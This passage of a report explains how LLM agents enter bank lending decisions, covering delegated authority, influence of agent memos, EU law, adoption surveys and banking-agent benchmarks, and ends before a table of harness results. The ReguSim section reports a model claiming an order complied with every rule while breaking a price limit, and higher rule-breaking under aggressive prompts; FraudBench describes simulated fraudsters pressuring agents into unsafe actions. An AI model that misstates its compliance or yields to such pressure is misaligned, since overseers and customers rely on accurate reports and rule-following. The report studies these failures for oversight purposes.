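# Large language model agents in bank decisions: from assistance to decision reference, and the oversight this requires

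## How a bank reaches a decision, and where an agent enters

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language. An LLM agent uses such a model to plan steps, call tools and data sources, and complete a task. Banks have started to give agents some of the work that precedes a decision, such as reading an applicant's accounts, checking a file against policy or drafting the memo that a loan officer signs. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes banks as moving quickly on AI in operations and risk management and more cautiously on core financial decisions. In lending, operational work and core decisions are hard to separate because the decision depends on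 paperwork prepared earlier.

### One loan, from application to monitoring

A hypothetical bakery asks its bank for $200,000 to fit out a second shop. A relationship manager, the banker who looks after business customers, takes the application and opens a file. The file contains several years of accounts, tax returns, bank statements, the lease, a credit-bureau report and a valuation of whatever the owner offers as security.

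The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body of bank supervisors, lists in *General credit risk management* (2026) what a bank should consider and document before it approves a loan. The list includes the purpose of the credit, the source of repayment, the borrower's repayment history and present capacity to repay, the proposed terms, and whether any collateral is adequate and enforceable. For a business borrower, the bank should also consider the owner's expertise and the state of the sector.

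An analyst then works out whether the bakery can carry the debt. Suppose it generates $78,000 of cash a year and would owe $60,000 a year in payments on its old and new loans. Its coverage ratio would be 78,000 / 60,000 = 1.30, above the bank's minimum of 1.25, so the bakery passes. But $9,000 of that cash came from selling a delivery van, which will not happen again next year. Without the sale, the ratio is 69,000 / 60,000 = 1.15, and the bakery fails. The calculation alone does not reveal this, so the analyst has to notice the sale in the notes to the accounts and judge that it matters. A generous valuation of the owner's house would not make up for the shortfall, because the Basel Committee wants banks to lend primarily on the borrower's capacity to repay and rejects collateral as a substitute for a full assessment.

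The analyst writes up the findings in a credit memo, usually a few pages on the borrower, the request, the numbers, the risks and any departure from policy. It ends with a recommendation to approve, refuse, or approve on conditions, such as a smaller loan. The person who approves the loan may never meet the baker and knows the business largely through this memo. They can open the full file, but they read the memo first and on a busy day may read nothing else.

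After approval, the bank prepares the loan agreement, pays out the money and begins monitoring. Staff collect the borrower's new accounts, check that the borrower keeps to the agreed conditions, watch for late payments and revise the loan's internal risk rating when things change. The memo stays in the credit file, which the Basel Committee expects to hold enough information to track the decisions made and the history of the credit. A reviewer two years later will therefore read the same pages as the approver.

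### Who may say yes

The power to lend belongs to the bank as an institution, which gives individuals and committees delegated authority, meaning the power to decide or act on its behalf within stated limits. One officer might be able to approve loans up to $250,000 alone, while larger loans need two signatures or a committee. The Basel Committee describes this mix of individual, joint and committee authority as typical and says that approval powers should match the expertise of the people who hold them. It also asks for an audit trail that identifies the individuals or committees who gave input to a decision, as well as those who made it. An agent that drafts a memo gives input but is neither an individual nor a committee, and the wording leaves unclear whose name should be recorded for that input.

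Banks also separate the people who propose a loan from the people who approve it. The relationship manager wants to please the customer and may earn a bonus on loan volume, a conflict of interest that the Basel Committee warns about. For the same reason, a review function independent of the originating team sets or confirms the risk rating. The Committee's core principles, as reproduced by the regulatory information service Better Regulation, also call for separating the functions that commit the bank, pay out its funds and account for them. Small banks separate these roles less fully because a few people cover several jobs.

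Separating the proposer from the approver gives the bank a second look at the borrower by somebody with different interests. If both work from one agent's reading of the accounts, the bank may lose that second look even though two people still sign. Banks have had a similar problem when several of them share a large loan. Some rely too heavily on the analysis of the bank that arranged it, and the Basel Committee tells every participant to do its own.

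Banks oversee lending through what bankers call the three lines of defence. According to a Basel Committee summary reproduced by beSpacific, these are business units, risk management teams, and internal audit and control functions. The business units make the loans and are responsible for their risk. The second line sets limits, reviews credits and challenges the business units. It also includes compliance, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel Committee's host, calls a key component of that line and says should be independent. Internal audit checks whether the other two lines do what the board believes they do. The team using an agent should therefore not be the only team judging whether it works.

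### The scorecard, and how banks manage models

Machine recommendations in lending are much older than language models. A traditional credit scorecard turns a fixed set of inputs into one number. In the simplest kind, each answer earns points (more for a longer time in business, fewer for a missed payment), the software adds them up, and the bank compares the total with a cut-off. Newer models replace the addition with machine learning but still turn a fixed set of inputs into one number. One example is *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026), an academic prototype whose prediction model takes 18 inputs, including loan amount, income and the ratio of debt to income, and returns a probability of default. If that probability is 0.23 or more, the model classes the applicant as a likely defaulter.

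Tiwari trained the model on loans from the US platform Lending Club and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018, a year not included in the training data. It scored 0.71 on the standard ranking measure, which means that, given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, it assigns the higher risk to the defaulter about 71% of the time. This makes it useful for ranking many applications, but its prediction for any single application remains quite uncertain.

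In the bakery's case, a scorecard with an input for annual cash flow would use the figure of 78,000 as entered. It has no input for delivery vans, so whoever entered the figure made the judgement, knowingly or not. Supervisors have accepted this limitation for small loans. The European Banking Authority (EBA) confirmed in the consultation feedback to its *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020) that lenders may use automatic models such as scorecards for small loans, subject to conditions.

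Those conditions are part of model risk management. The Financial Stability Board defines model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused models. To limit this risk, staff who did not build the model validate it before use, someone with authority approves it for a stated purpose, and the bank keeps checking that it still works. The checking has to continue because default rates change. In Tiwari's data, 19.7% of the loans from 2007 to 2016 ended in default, compared with 23.1% of those from 2017 and 15.8% of those from 2018. A scorecard is well suited to this process because its inputs are listed, the same file always gives the same score, and a validator can run it on fifty thousand old loans and count the mistakes. Agents are less well suited to it, and the US guidance on model risk, which regulators revised in April 2026, does not cover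 them.

### How an agent works through a file

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) treats an agent in finance as an architecture in which the language model is only one of several parts. The software around the model sets its instructions, tools, memory and order of steps. Engineers call it the harness, or sometimes scaffolding or orchestration.

For the bakery's application, the harness first gives the model a list of available tools and the goal of preparing a credit memo under the bank's small-business policy. The model then produces a plan, perhaps to check that the file is complete, extract the figures, compute the coverage ratio, compare it with policy and write the memo.

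The model then makes its first tool call. A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a database itself. It writes a short structured request that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs, such as "fetch the 2025 accounts for this customer". The harness, which is ordinary software, runs the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model uses that result to generate its next step. If the March bank statement is missing, the next call may send the customer a request for it. If the accounts are there, the model may call a calculator and then look up the minimum ratio in the policy manual. The loop continues until the model produces the memo or the harness stops it.

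Larger systems split the work among several agents. One extracts the figures, another compares them with policy, and a third drafts the memo. A hand-off occurs when one agent's output becomes the next agent's input, and Han points out that hand-offs make later steps causally dependent on earlier ones. Suppose the extracting agent passes on "cash flow: $78,000" and drops the note about the van. The policy agent then does correct arithmetic on a misleading number, and the drafting agent writes a fluent memo recommending approval. A setting in the harness controls whether the drafting agent receives the notes to the accounts or only a table of figures, and for this borrower that setting could determine the recommendation. Han calls orchestration "a hidden policy layer" because rearranging the agents can change what a bank does even when the model stays the same.

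Unlike a scorecard, which has a fixed list of inputs, an agent can read the note about the van, weigh it and mention it in the memo. But the evidence behind its recommendation depends on the steps it took in working through the file, and a second run may take different steps. The Financial Stability Board gives the example of an agent that, because its language model is probabilistic, might duplicate tasks, do them in the wrong order or attempt something it is not permitted to do. A validator therefore has to examine the sequence of steps as well as the final answer. Han calls the record of that sequence the execution trace.

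A bank can use both, because the agent can call the scorecard as one of its tools. Tiwari arranged CredWise roughly this way. A human reviewer receives the default probability, the relevant passages of lending policy and the results of database queries as separate pieces of evidence, and then decides. The agent layer sent 43 of 45 test requests to the right component. This shows that the parts can work together, but the test cases were few and all written in advance, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would handle a real bakery's paperwork.

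### Where banks have put agents so far

Agents have entered the lending process at different points. The first agent at TD, the Canadian-American bank, assembles mortgage application files by gathering missing documents and verifying data (Crosman, 2026, *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*). An underwriter still reads the file but gets it sooner.

Other systems do part of the analysis and draft the memo. The Financial Stability Board describes a medium-sized regional bank whose "AI Approver Assistant" uses generative AI to extract data from small-business applications, write the credit narrative and flag risks. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. Accuracy in extracting financial data was "over 80%", which could leave nearly one item in five wrong, and the bakery example shows that a single item can move a borrower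 across a threshold. Credit approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material, but that rating doesn't show whether the content was accurate. The system also matched manual review at spotting data inconsistencies and possible fraud in every test case, though the Board does not give the number of cases.

Customers Bank in Pennsylvania has tried to shorten the whole process from application to closing. PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026) reports that a pilot closed loans in seven days, compared with a typical wait of 30 to 60 days. These results all come from the banks' own projects. They give good reason to think that agents save time, but little information about whether the loans are better or worse.

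### A thousand files a week

A hypothetical bank handles 1,000 small-business loan files a week, including the bakery's; this figure is also illustrative. An agent reads each file and drafts a memo recommending approval, refusal or escalation to a more senior or specialist colleague. A loan officer with delegated authority reads the memo before signing. The officer can open the full file and depart from the recommendation. On Han's scale of delegated autonomy, which runs from assisting to acting alone, this agent only recommends.

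At this volume, an agent that gets one file in a hundred wrong sends officers ten faulty memos every week, or about 520 a year. Human analysts make mistakes too, quite possibly more of them, but twenty analysts have different habits, and one may catch the van sale that another missed. An agent that treats equipment sales as ordinary income is likely to do so wherever they appear, and the files go to different officers who have no reason to compare them.

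The bank's savings depend on whether officers check the memos against the accounts. An officer who does this for every application saves little more than the time it takes to write a memo. One who relies on the memo alone can get through many more files in a day, but will approve the bakery at a ratio of 1.30 unless the memo mentions the van.

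## When an agent's output becomes the basis of a decision

If an officer checks the agent's memo on the bakery against the bakery's accounts, the memo is an auxiliary tool. It saves effort, but the officer still forms a judgement from the underlying material. If the officer signs after reading only the memo, the same memo is a decision reference, meaning an output that the person deciding uses as the main basis of the decision while remaining formally free to depart from it. A system becomes the decision-maker when its output takes effect without anybody judging the case, as when software declines a credit-card application and sends the letter itself.

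Whether an agent serves as a tool or a reference depends on how its output is used, so nobody can tell which it is by inspecting the software or the vendor's contract. An officer who checks the agent's memos carefully on Monday may rely on them on Friday, when forty files are waiting. Officers who find few errors may also check less often over several months, which is a form of automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking). Memos that the bank approved as a drafting aid can then become the main basis of its lending, even though nobody has changed the agent, the policy or anyone's authority.

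Approvers have long known borrowers mainly through an analyst's memo, and relying on such a reference isn't a fault in itself. But approvers who work with analysts learn which ones are careless about leases, and can call an analyst to ask why a figure looks odd. The same habits may mislead an approver who treats an agent as another colleague. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board dropped a draft guideline that recommended treating AI as "synthetic employees", according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Under the final guidance, firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

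### Authority granted and authority exercised

Han sorts financial agents into four levels by how much authority the bank has delegated to them. The examples below are Han's. The last column adds the role the output can take on in practice.

| Level | In lending | In compliance | Role of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieve credit data | Retrieve evidence | Usually a tool; a reference if staff read nothing else |
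| Recommend | Recommend terms | Recommend how to dispose of an alert | Tool or reference |
| Act with approval | Issue approved terms | Close or escalate an alert | Often a reference, because the approver starts from a finished proposal |
| Act autonomously | Approve, deny or price a loan | Monitor and act | Decision-maker |

Han argues that a bank needs to keep more evidence at each higher level. On this view, an agent that only summarises an applicant's file leaves the lending decision to a human reviewer, while the same agent with authority to deny the loan requires much more explanation and auditing. This is right about formal authority but less convincing about influence, because a summary can determine the outcome when the reviewer reads nothing else. A bank that sets its record-keeping by level alone will therefore keep too few records for an assistant that its officers have come to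 depend on.

Global Finance's *AI In Finance* describes an assistant of this kind, BBVA Peru's Blue Buddy, which searches product manuals, regulations and internal procedures to answer questions. If a banker asks it which form a customer needs, the answer is a convenience. But if the banker asks whether policy allows a loan to a business less than two years old, receives a "no", and turns the customer away, the answer is the main basis of a refusal. Because the customer never applied, there may be no credit file in which to record it.

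In payments, a single human approval can govern a great many transactions that no person will look at. The Financial Stability Board's June draft describes a large international bank whose agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the bank credits it with contributing to a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses. A loan officer who accepts a bad memo makes one bad loan, but if an analyst accepts a badly drawn rule, thousands of customers may find their cards declined.

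The Mills Review, a report on AI in retail financial services, centres its "spectrum of autonomy" on the human role. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, people move along the spectrum from performing and directing individual tasks towards setting boundaries, granting permissions and observing outcomes. This describes use more closely than Han's levels do. However, an officer who stops opening the files has moved some way along the spectrum without anyone granting a permission.

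### Measuring the influence of a recommendation

A bank can measure how much its officers depend on recommendations by running an experiment on past files. It takes closed applications, removes any sign of how they ended, and prepares two versions of the memo for each, one recommending approval and one recommending refusal. A random draw determines which version an officer sees. The officer can open the full file, as in ordinary work, and then decides. The influence of the recommendation is:

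influence = approval rate after "approve" − approval rate after "refuse"

Suppose the bank uses 400 files, 200 with each recommendation, and officers approve 164 of those marked "approve" (82%) and 68 of those marked "refuse" (34%). The influence is 82 − 34 = 48 percentage points. Because the recommendations were assigned at random, the two groups contain similar borrowers on average, so the difference in approvals reflects the memos. The margin of error is about eight points either way, and wider if only a few officers take part.

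If we also assume that no officer would refuse a file when the memo recommends approval but approve the same file when it recommends refusal, the result implies that officers would approve 34% of the files and refuse 18% whichever memo they saw. The decision depends on the recommendation for the remaining 48%. That would be about 480 of the bank's 1,000 applications a week if its live files resemble the test files.

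Banks can more easily track the override rate, the share of cases in which a person departs from the agent's recommendation. But a low rate may mean either that officers are following the agent or that they are reading the same accounts and independently reaching the same conclusion. Randomising the recommendations separates these explanations. The recommendations no longer depend on the agent's assessment of the borrower, so an officer who has read the accounts will often have reason to disagree.

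The bank should look at the two approval rates as well as the difference between them. Rates of 50% and 2% also differ by 48 points, but at a bank with those rates, a recommendation to refuse is close to binding, while a recommendation to approve leaves the decision open. An applicant whom the agent wrongly recommends refusing has almost no chance of getting the loan there. With rates of 82% and 34%, the same applicant still gets it about one time in three.

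If the bank changes only the last line of the memo, the officer may notice that the reasons support the opposite recommendation. Rewriting the reasons too measures the influence of the whole argument, and running both versions shows how much of that influence comes from the reasons. The bank should also mix the altered memos with genuine ones, because officers who see one absurd recommendation after another will stop trusting any of them. Even then, officers who know they are in a study probably check more than they do on a busy day, so the result is likely to understate how much they usually depend on the memos.

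Repeating the experiment with memos by human analysts is a better guide to whether the agent has become a reference than any fixed number of points. If analysts' recommendations shift approvals by 45 points, the officers' dependence on recommendations mostly predates the agent. If they shift approvals by 15, the bank has created a new dependence by introducing the agent. Neither result shows whether the loans are good, and an agent that judges borrowers better than the officers do would improve lending by influencing their decisions.

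The experiment's largest omission is the agent's choice of facts. Both versions of the bakery's memo might give its cash flow as $78,000 and leave out the van. Officers could ignore the recommendation, giving a measured influence of zero, and still approve the loan because of what the agent left out. To detect this, the bank has to randomise the facts too, for example by mentioning the van sale in half the memos and comparing approval rates. It can do this only for facts that somebody has already found in the file. The experiment also doesn't distinguish approvals by loan amount, so it would not detect an agent that persuades officers to lend $120,000 instead of $200,000.

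### Three hard cases

A covenant is a condition that a borrower accepts in a loan agreement, such as keeping its coverage ratio above 1.20. Suppose the bakery already has a loan with this covenant and breached it last year. The agent writes a two-page summary of the file, with no recommendation, and omits the breach. The officer carefully considers everything in the summary and approves the new loan.

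The officer would sincerely describe this as an independent judgement, and it was independent in the sense that nobody told the officer what to conclude. But the judgement rested on the agent's selection of facts, and an officer who knew of the breach might well have refused the loan or asked for security. The summary was a decision reference because it was the main basis of the decision, even though it is at the lowest level of Han's scale. If the officer had opened the existing loan agreement, the same two-page summary would have been a tool rather than a decision reference. The term therefore has to cover accounts of the facts as well as recommendations.

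An agent that only orders the queue can still make decisions. Suppose it ranks the week's 1,000 loan applications, and officers read each file in full without seeing any summary. If they get through all 1,000, the ranking affects only how long each applicant waits, which may matter to the applicant but doesn't determine who gets a loan. If the officers have time for only 950, and each Monday the agent places new files above the leftovers, some of the lowest-ranked applications may never reach an officer. The agent is still a tool for deciding on the files that officers read, but it also decides which files they read, because no person considers that question. Since one system can have different roles in different decisions, a bank has to assess its role in each decision separately.

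Loan monitoring is a real example of software directing a bank's attention. The Financial Stability Board describes a large regional bank that uses machine-learning models to flag small businesses with early signs of cash-flow trouble. In 2022 the models identified more than 95% of the small-business loans that later went bad, at least three months before repayment problems began, so the bank could offer those borrowers a new repayment schedule. The models largely determined which borrowers the bank contacted, though they did not set the terms. The bank reports that more than 80% of the borrowers it flagged avoided default, although some of them might have recovered without help.

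In the third case, an officer reads the accounts and writes down a view before opening the agent's memo. The officer has agreed with the agent 500 times in a row because its recommendations have been good, and would reject a false one. The memo is therefore a tool for this officer, even though an override rate of zero looks like rubber-stamping.

Another officer with the same record never opens the accounts, because the bank's tests show that the agent is right 98% of the time. This officer also has good reasons for agreeing, but they are reasons to trust the agent and would apply equally to every borrower in the pile. Here the memo is a decision reference. Relying on it may be sensible if checking takes a lot of work and finds little. But the bank loses a second judgement about the individual borrower, and it should not count the officer's signature as one.

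### When EU law treats a score as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a related question in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells this score to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only gave lenders information and that they made the decisions themselves.

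The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the process might fall outside Article 22 because the lender's staff were involved.

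The Court took a broader view of a decision, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that a narrower view would leave a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the bureau that could explain it would avoid the duty to do so by saying that the lender made the decision.

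In this report's terms, the Court treated some decision references as legally equivalent to decision-makers. A score can fall into this category even when the lender is formally free to depart from it, if the lender hardly ever does so. The Court's finding about "almost all cases" corresponds to one of the two rates in the influence experiment, the approval rate after "refuse". A bank with approval rates of 50% and 2% would therefore have more reason to worry about the judgment than one with rates of 82% and 34%, although both have an influence of 48 points. The comparison is only approximate, because the Court relied on evidence of lenders' practice and set no numerical threshold.

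It is less certain how far the reasoning extends to an agent inside a bank. The gap between bureau and lender largely disappears when one institution runs the agent and makes the loan. Unlike a single number, a memo also gives the officer reasons to examine. But an officer who signs every refusal without opening the file draws on the memo at least as strongly as SCHUFA's customers drew on the score. The bank would then have a weak argument that the signature makes the decision human. The GDPR protects individuals, so the question would arise for a baker who trades in their own name or whose personal finances the bank assesses for a guarantee, but generally not when the bank assesses a limited company's finances.

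### How the AI Act classifies credit systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes some AI systems as high-risk because of their purpose. Annex III lists these purposes, which include evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or establishing their credit score, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. High-risk systems are subject to requirements that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Like the GDPR, the creditworthiness entry concerns natural persons, so it does not cover an agent that assesses only incorporated businesses.

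Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. A system can qualify, for example, if it performs only a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task for an assessment. An agent that checks whether a mortgage application contains all the required payslips would probably qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must document why it applies.

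Two features of the article count against treating every memo as "preparatory" just because it comes before a signature. First, the reference to material influence makes the exemption hard to claim for a memo that settles the outcome in nearly half of all cases. An influence experiment would be useful evidence, though the Act doesn't require one. Second, a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, regardless of the exemption. Profiling includes the automated evaluation of a person's economic situation or reliability, and an agent that reads someone's bank statements and judges whether they can afford a loan is very probably doing that.

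Bank staff may use a tool for something other than its intended purpose. For example, a vendor may sell a general document summariser, and a bank's officers may come to rely on its summaries when they lend to individuals. The bank is then using the tool to evaluate creditworthiness, even though the software hasn't changed. Under the Act, a firm that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. A bank therefore needs to monitor how staff use such tools after it buys them.

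Under the Act as adopted, the duties on listed high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III. Banks should take the applicable date from the current consolidated text, because the 2024 version may be out of date.

### How far banks have gone

Banks already automate some credit decisions, mostly with older kinds of software. The Financial Stability Board's draft reports that several banks use traditional AI models to approve or decline applications, particularly for credit cards and car loans. Some also use them for requests for a higher credit limit. These models often draw on information outside the usual credit file, such as payment behaviour and cash flow.

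ING told S&P Global (2025) that it now approves 65% of its unsecured consumer loans in the Netherlands within five minutes, following a project that began three years earlier. Five minutes leaves little time for a person to study a file, which suggests that software decides most of these cases. ING also said that its market share had risen from 9% to more than 25%, which gives competing banks a motive to speed up too.

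Banks have so far given language-model agents less authority than these older models. The Board attributes banks' caution in core customer-facing decisions to concerns about explainability and greater risk. Evident Insights' *Why agentic is so hard* finds that banks such as BNY and Capital One keep people in the loop "at every turn" when they launch agentic tools. Executives there described obstacles including overloaded risk teams, the risk of hacking, the difficulty of tracing errors in complex tasks, and the work of connecting agents to mainframes. These findings are good evidence that few agents act alone on credit, but weak evidence about how much people rely on them, because a person can approve every step and still base each approval on what the agent wrote. The small-business approvers who rated most of an AI assistant's content as valuable reference material were also in the loop.

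The broadest figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 628 organisations, including 203 fintechs and 149 traditional financial institutions. Of the financial firms, 52% were adopting agentic AI, with 29% still piloting it and 23% further along. Adoption was 57% among fintechs and 45% among traditional institutions.

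Credit is a smaller part of this than the headline suggests. Four of the five most common uses of AI were in the back office, led by process automation at 79%. Credit risk modelling reached 54%, but that figure includes pilots and all types of AI, so a bank testing a new machine-learning scorecard would count. Only 14% of firms regarded AI as transformational to their strategy, and 55% had difficulty measuring its value, as did 76% of large institutions.

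Firms may also mean different things by "agent". *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises readers to take adoption claims with "a pinch of salt", since there is no clear definition or way to gauge the return on investment. Global Finance quotes a similar remark about the fine line between true agentic AI and a simple agent or robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed steps. Two banks that have each put a language model at the front of an old automated workflow could give different answers to a survey question about agents. The 52% is best read as a measure of interest and experimentation.

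For its next project, ING said in December 2025 that it planned to start using agentic AI in 2026 to "initiate and complete mortgage applications". The AI would automate data collection and credit checks, while people would continue to give personal advice. The bank hoped to cut processing from weeks to days and eventually to minutes. But an adviser can help a couple choose between a fixed and a variable rate without having any say in whether the bank lends to them. If processing does fall to minutes, people will also have less time to examine the agent's credit check.

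Expectations for agentic AI far exceed both current use and plans. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 81% of firms thought agentic AI would be "meaningfully achieved" by 2030. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 76% of banks "expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031", based on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft.

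The companies behind this survey have a commercial interest in its subject, since SAS sells AI governance software and Microsoft sells the models and computing services on which many banks would run their agents. The survey's main message is that banks are adopting AI quickly without the governance to match. Only 18% had fully operational governance processes embedded in their work. That message suits a seller of governance products, but it could still be true, and the Cambridge results support part of it. In the vendors' survey, 41% of banks reported using agentic AI, which is close to Cambridge's 45% for traditional institutions, although the two surveys asked different people and Cambridge included pilots.

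The 76% figure is easy to misread. It records what bankers expect, which may include what they think their competitors will do. It covers risk decisions as well as credit decisions, so blocking a suspicious card payment could qualify. An "autonomous" decision also need not be made by a language-model agent. A bank whose conventional model already approves car loans could count towards the 76% if it expects to approve more loans that way by 2031, even if it never lets an agent decide on a loan like the bakery's.

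## What it means for an agent to know banking

How far a bank should trust an agent with a loan like the bakery's depends partly on how well the agent knows banking. A general language model has learned a lot about lending from its training text, but that text doesn't include the bank's own policy manual. The bank or its vendor has to supply the missing sector knowledge (the banking facts, rules, policies and working practices an agent can draw on). They can do this by training the model further, letting it search documents, writing instructions for it, or giving it tools.

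### Four ways to supply the knowledge

A language model's output depends on billions of numbers called weights, which engineers set by training. To fine-tune a model for banking, they train it further on banking text or worked examples, adjusting the weights until it predicts them better. A cheaper method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ryt Bank, a Malaysian digital bank, built a payments assistant this way. Its four agents share one in-house model, each with its own adapter. The agent that identifies customers' requests was trained on about 100,000 examples, so it can recognize "tsfr 200 to bank acc" as a payment.

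Fine-tuning is better for teaching an agent habits, such as reading customers' shorthand, than for teaching it rules that change. Suppose a bank trains its credit agent on old memos from when the minimum coverage ratio was 1.20, then raises the minimum to 1.25. The old figure stays in the weights until the bank retrains the model, and the agent may use it in some memos and not in others. The bank can inspect the training examples and test the finished model, but it can't read the ratio directly from the weights.

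With retrieval, the bank splits its policies and case files into passages and indexes them. When the agent needs a rule, the harness searches the index and gives the model the best matches. A new policy takes effect as soon as someone replaces the document, although a forgotten copy of the old manual can still turn up in searches. The typical failure is a missed passage, as when an agent searches for "minimum coverage ratio", finds 1.25, and never sees the section that says not to count money from equipment sales. The bank can inspect retrieval fairly well, because it can read the documents and log which passages the model received.

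*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) estimates how much imperfect search reduces a banking agent's ability to handle fraud attempts safely. Simulated fraudsters try to talk the agent into unsafe actions. Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 64.5% of the attempts safely when the test supplied the relevant policy documents, and 51.0% when the model had to find them among 698 documents. The size of the drop is uncertain because each setting had only one run and only 21 of the 107 tasks came with a list of relevant documents.

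The bank can also write its policy into the model's instructions, which staff can read and correct in minutes. When someone reports a new way of tricking Ryt Bank's assistant, engineers block it within hours by editing a prompt, and later train the same defence into an adapter. Instructions become outdated when a committee changes a limit and nobody updates the prompt. Even current instructions can fail. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) warns that a model working from a fixed guidebook may miss a violation when it has to derive the decisive fact. The bakery's true ratio of 1.15 is such a fact, because it appears nowhere in the accounts.

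Tools such as calculators, credit-bureau lookups and scorecards move some of the knowledge out of the model and into code that engineers can read and test like any other software. They become outdated when their data or a threshold in their code does. They fail when the model doesn't call them or gives them the wrong figure, such as the bakery's cash flow with the van sale included. Tools can also block an action. At Ryt Bank, ordinary software checks the balance, the transaction limits and the money-laundering screening after the assistant has assembled a payment. This is a hard gate, a rule that software outside the model enforces and the model cannot reinterpret. A Santander experiment has compared hard gates with written policies.

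A prototype at Erste Bank combines some of these methods for loans to companies. According to *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), it extracts rules from the bank's lending policies and checks each application against them. It flags missing information, possible violations and policy exceptions, which are departures the policy permits if staff document them. Extracting the rules first lets a credit officer check them before any agent applies them.

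### Knowing a rule, following it and judging without one

An agent that answers 1.25 when asked for the minimum coverage ratio knows the rule. The relationship manager might add a note to the file saying that the baker has a competing offer and needs an answer today. If the agent still leaves out the van sale and reports 1.15, it is following the rule under pressure.

Knowing banking also requires judgement where the rules leave a question open. Suppose a café chain has written that it intends to buy bread from the second shop, and the bank's policy allows officers to count income that is "reasonably certain". The policy doesn't settle whether a letter of intent from a two-year-old company is enough, and two good credit officers might disagree.

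*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated stock market to test separately whether a model knows the rules and whether it follows them. The model explains each order before submitting it, and fixed software then accepts or rejects it. In one session, the older model DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a stock had risen 15.4%, far beyond the 10% daily limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with every rule.

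Newer models also break rules they have been given. In runs from late September 2026, the software rejected 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. Some of these orders failed only for lack of cash or shares. Those that broke a market rule made up 8.0%, 11.5% and 11.8% of each model's orders, respectively. Astra's rate is low partly because it placed no orders in about 42% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude Fable.

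Instructions about style also seem to affect compliance. Under the same rules, Astra's rejection rate was 3.2% when the prompt described a conservative trader and 14.6% when it described an aggressive one. Kimi K3's rose from 9.0% to 28.8%, and Claude Fable's from 9.2% to 13.7%. The simulated prices also differed between the sessions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, but a bank should be careful about telling a credit agent to help close loans quickly.

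The trading test has a right answer for every order, so it cannot measure judgement. A second test by Luo and colleagues, which resembles a compliance analyst's work, comes a little closer to doing so. The model receives a few trades and classifies a marked one as part of a market manipulation or not. On F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, Kimi K3 got 70.9, Claude Fable 70.0 and Astra 60.6. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method much older than language models, scored 89.2 on the same visible records. It was trained on 900 labelled examples and the language models were given none, so the comparison favours it. But a bank with labelled past alerts could train such a classifier cheaply.

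The language models also relied on account names that hinted at the owner's role. Their scores fell by 8 to 18 points when the researchers replaced those names with neutral ones.

### One model in five harnesses

The harness controls which rules the model receives and whether anything checks its actions. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, measured how much this matters by changing only the harness.

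Huyut built a simulated retail bank with a 40-section manual, 13 tools that make changes, such as refunding a fee, and six that look up information. The main rules paraphrase EU law, including a customer's right to withdraw from a consumer loan within 14 days and the ban on telling customers that the bank has reported them for suspected money laundering. In every case the customer sends a second message, and pushes back in it if the right answer is to refuse. In half the cases the customer is also in a hurry and threatens to leave, and the instructions tell the agent that the bank will judge it on satisfaction and sales.

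Four open-weight models, the kind a bank can run on its own computers, each handled 156 cases in five harnesses, making 3,120 conversations. The harnesses were:

- **Pipeline:** the bank's software runs all the lookups first, and the model replies with a list of actions and a message to the customer.
- **Tool loop:** the model has the whole manual and calls one tool at a time.
- **Policy by search:** the same loop, but the model has to search the manual and gets two sections per search.
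- **Long history:** the tool loop plus 80 harmless entries about the customer's past.
- **Reviewer:** the tool loop, but a second copy of the model can block each action or message before it takes effect.

Software scored the agent's actions. A case was correct if the agent did everything the manual required and nothing it forbade. The table gives the percentage of correct cases.

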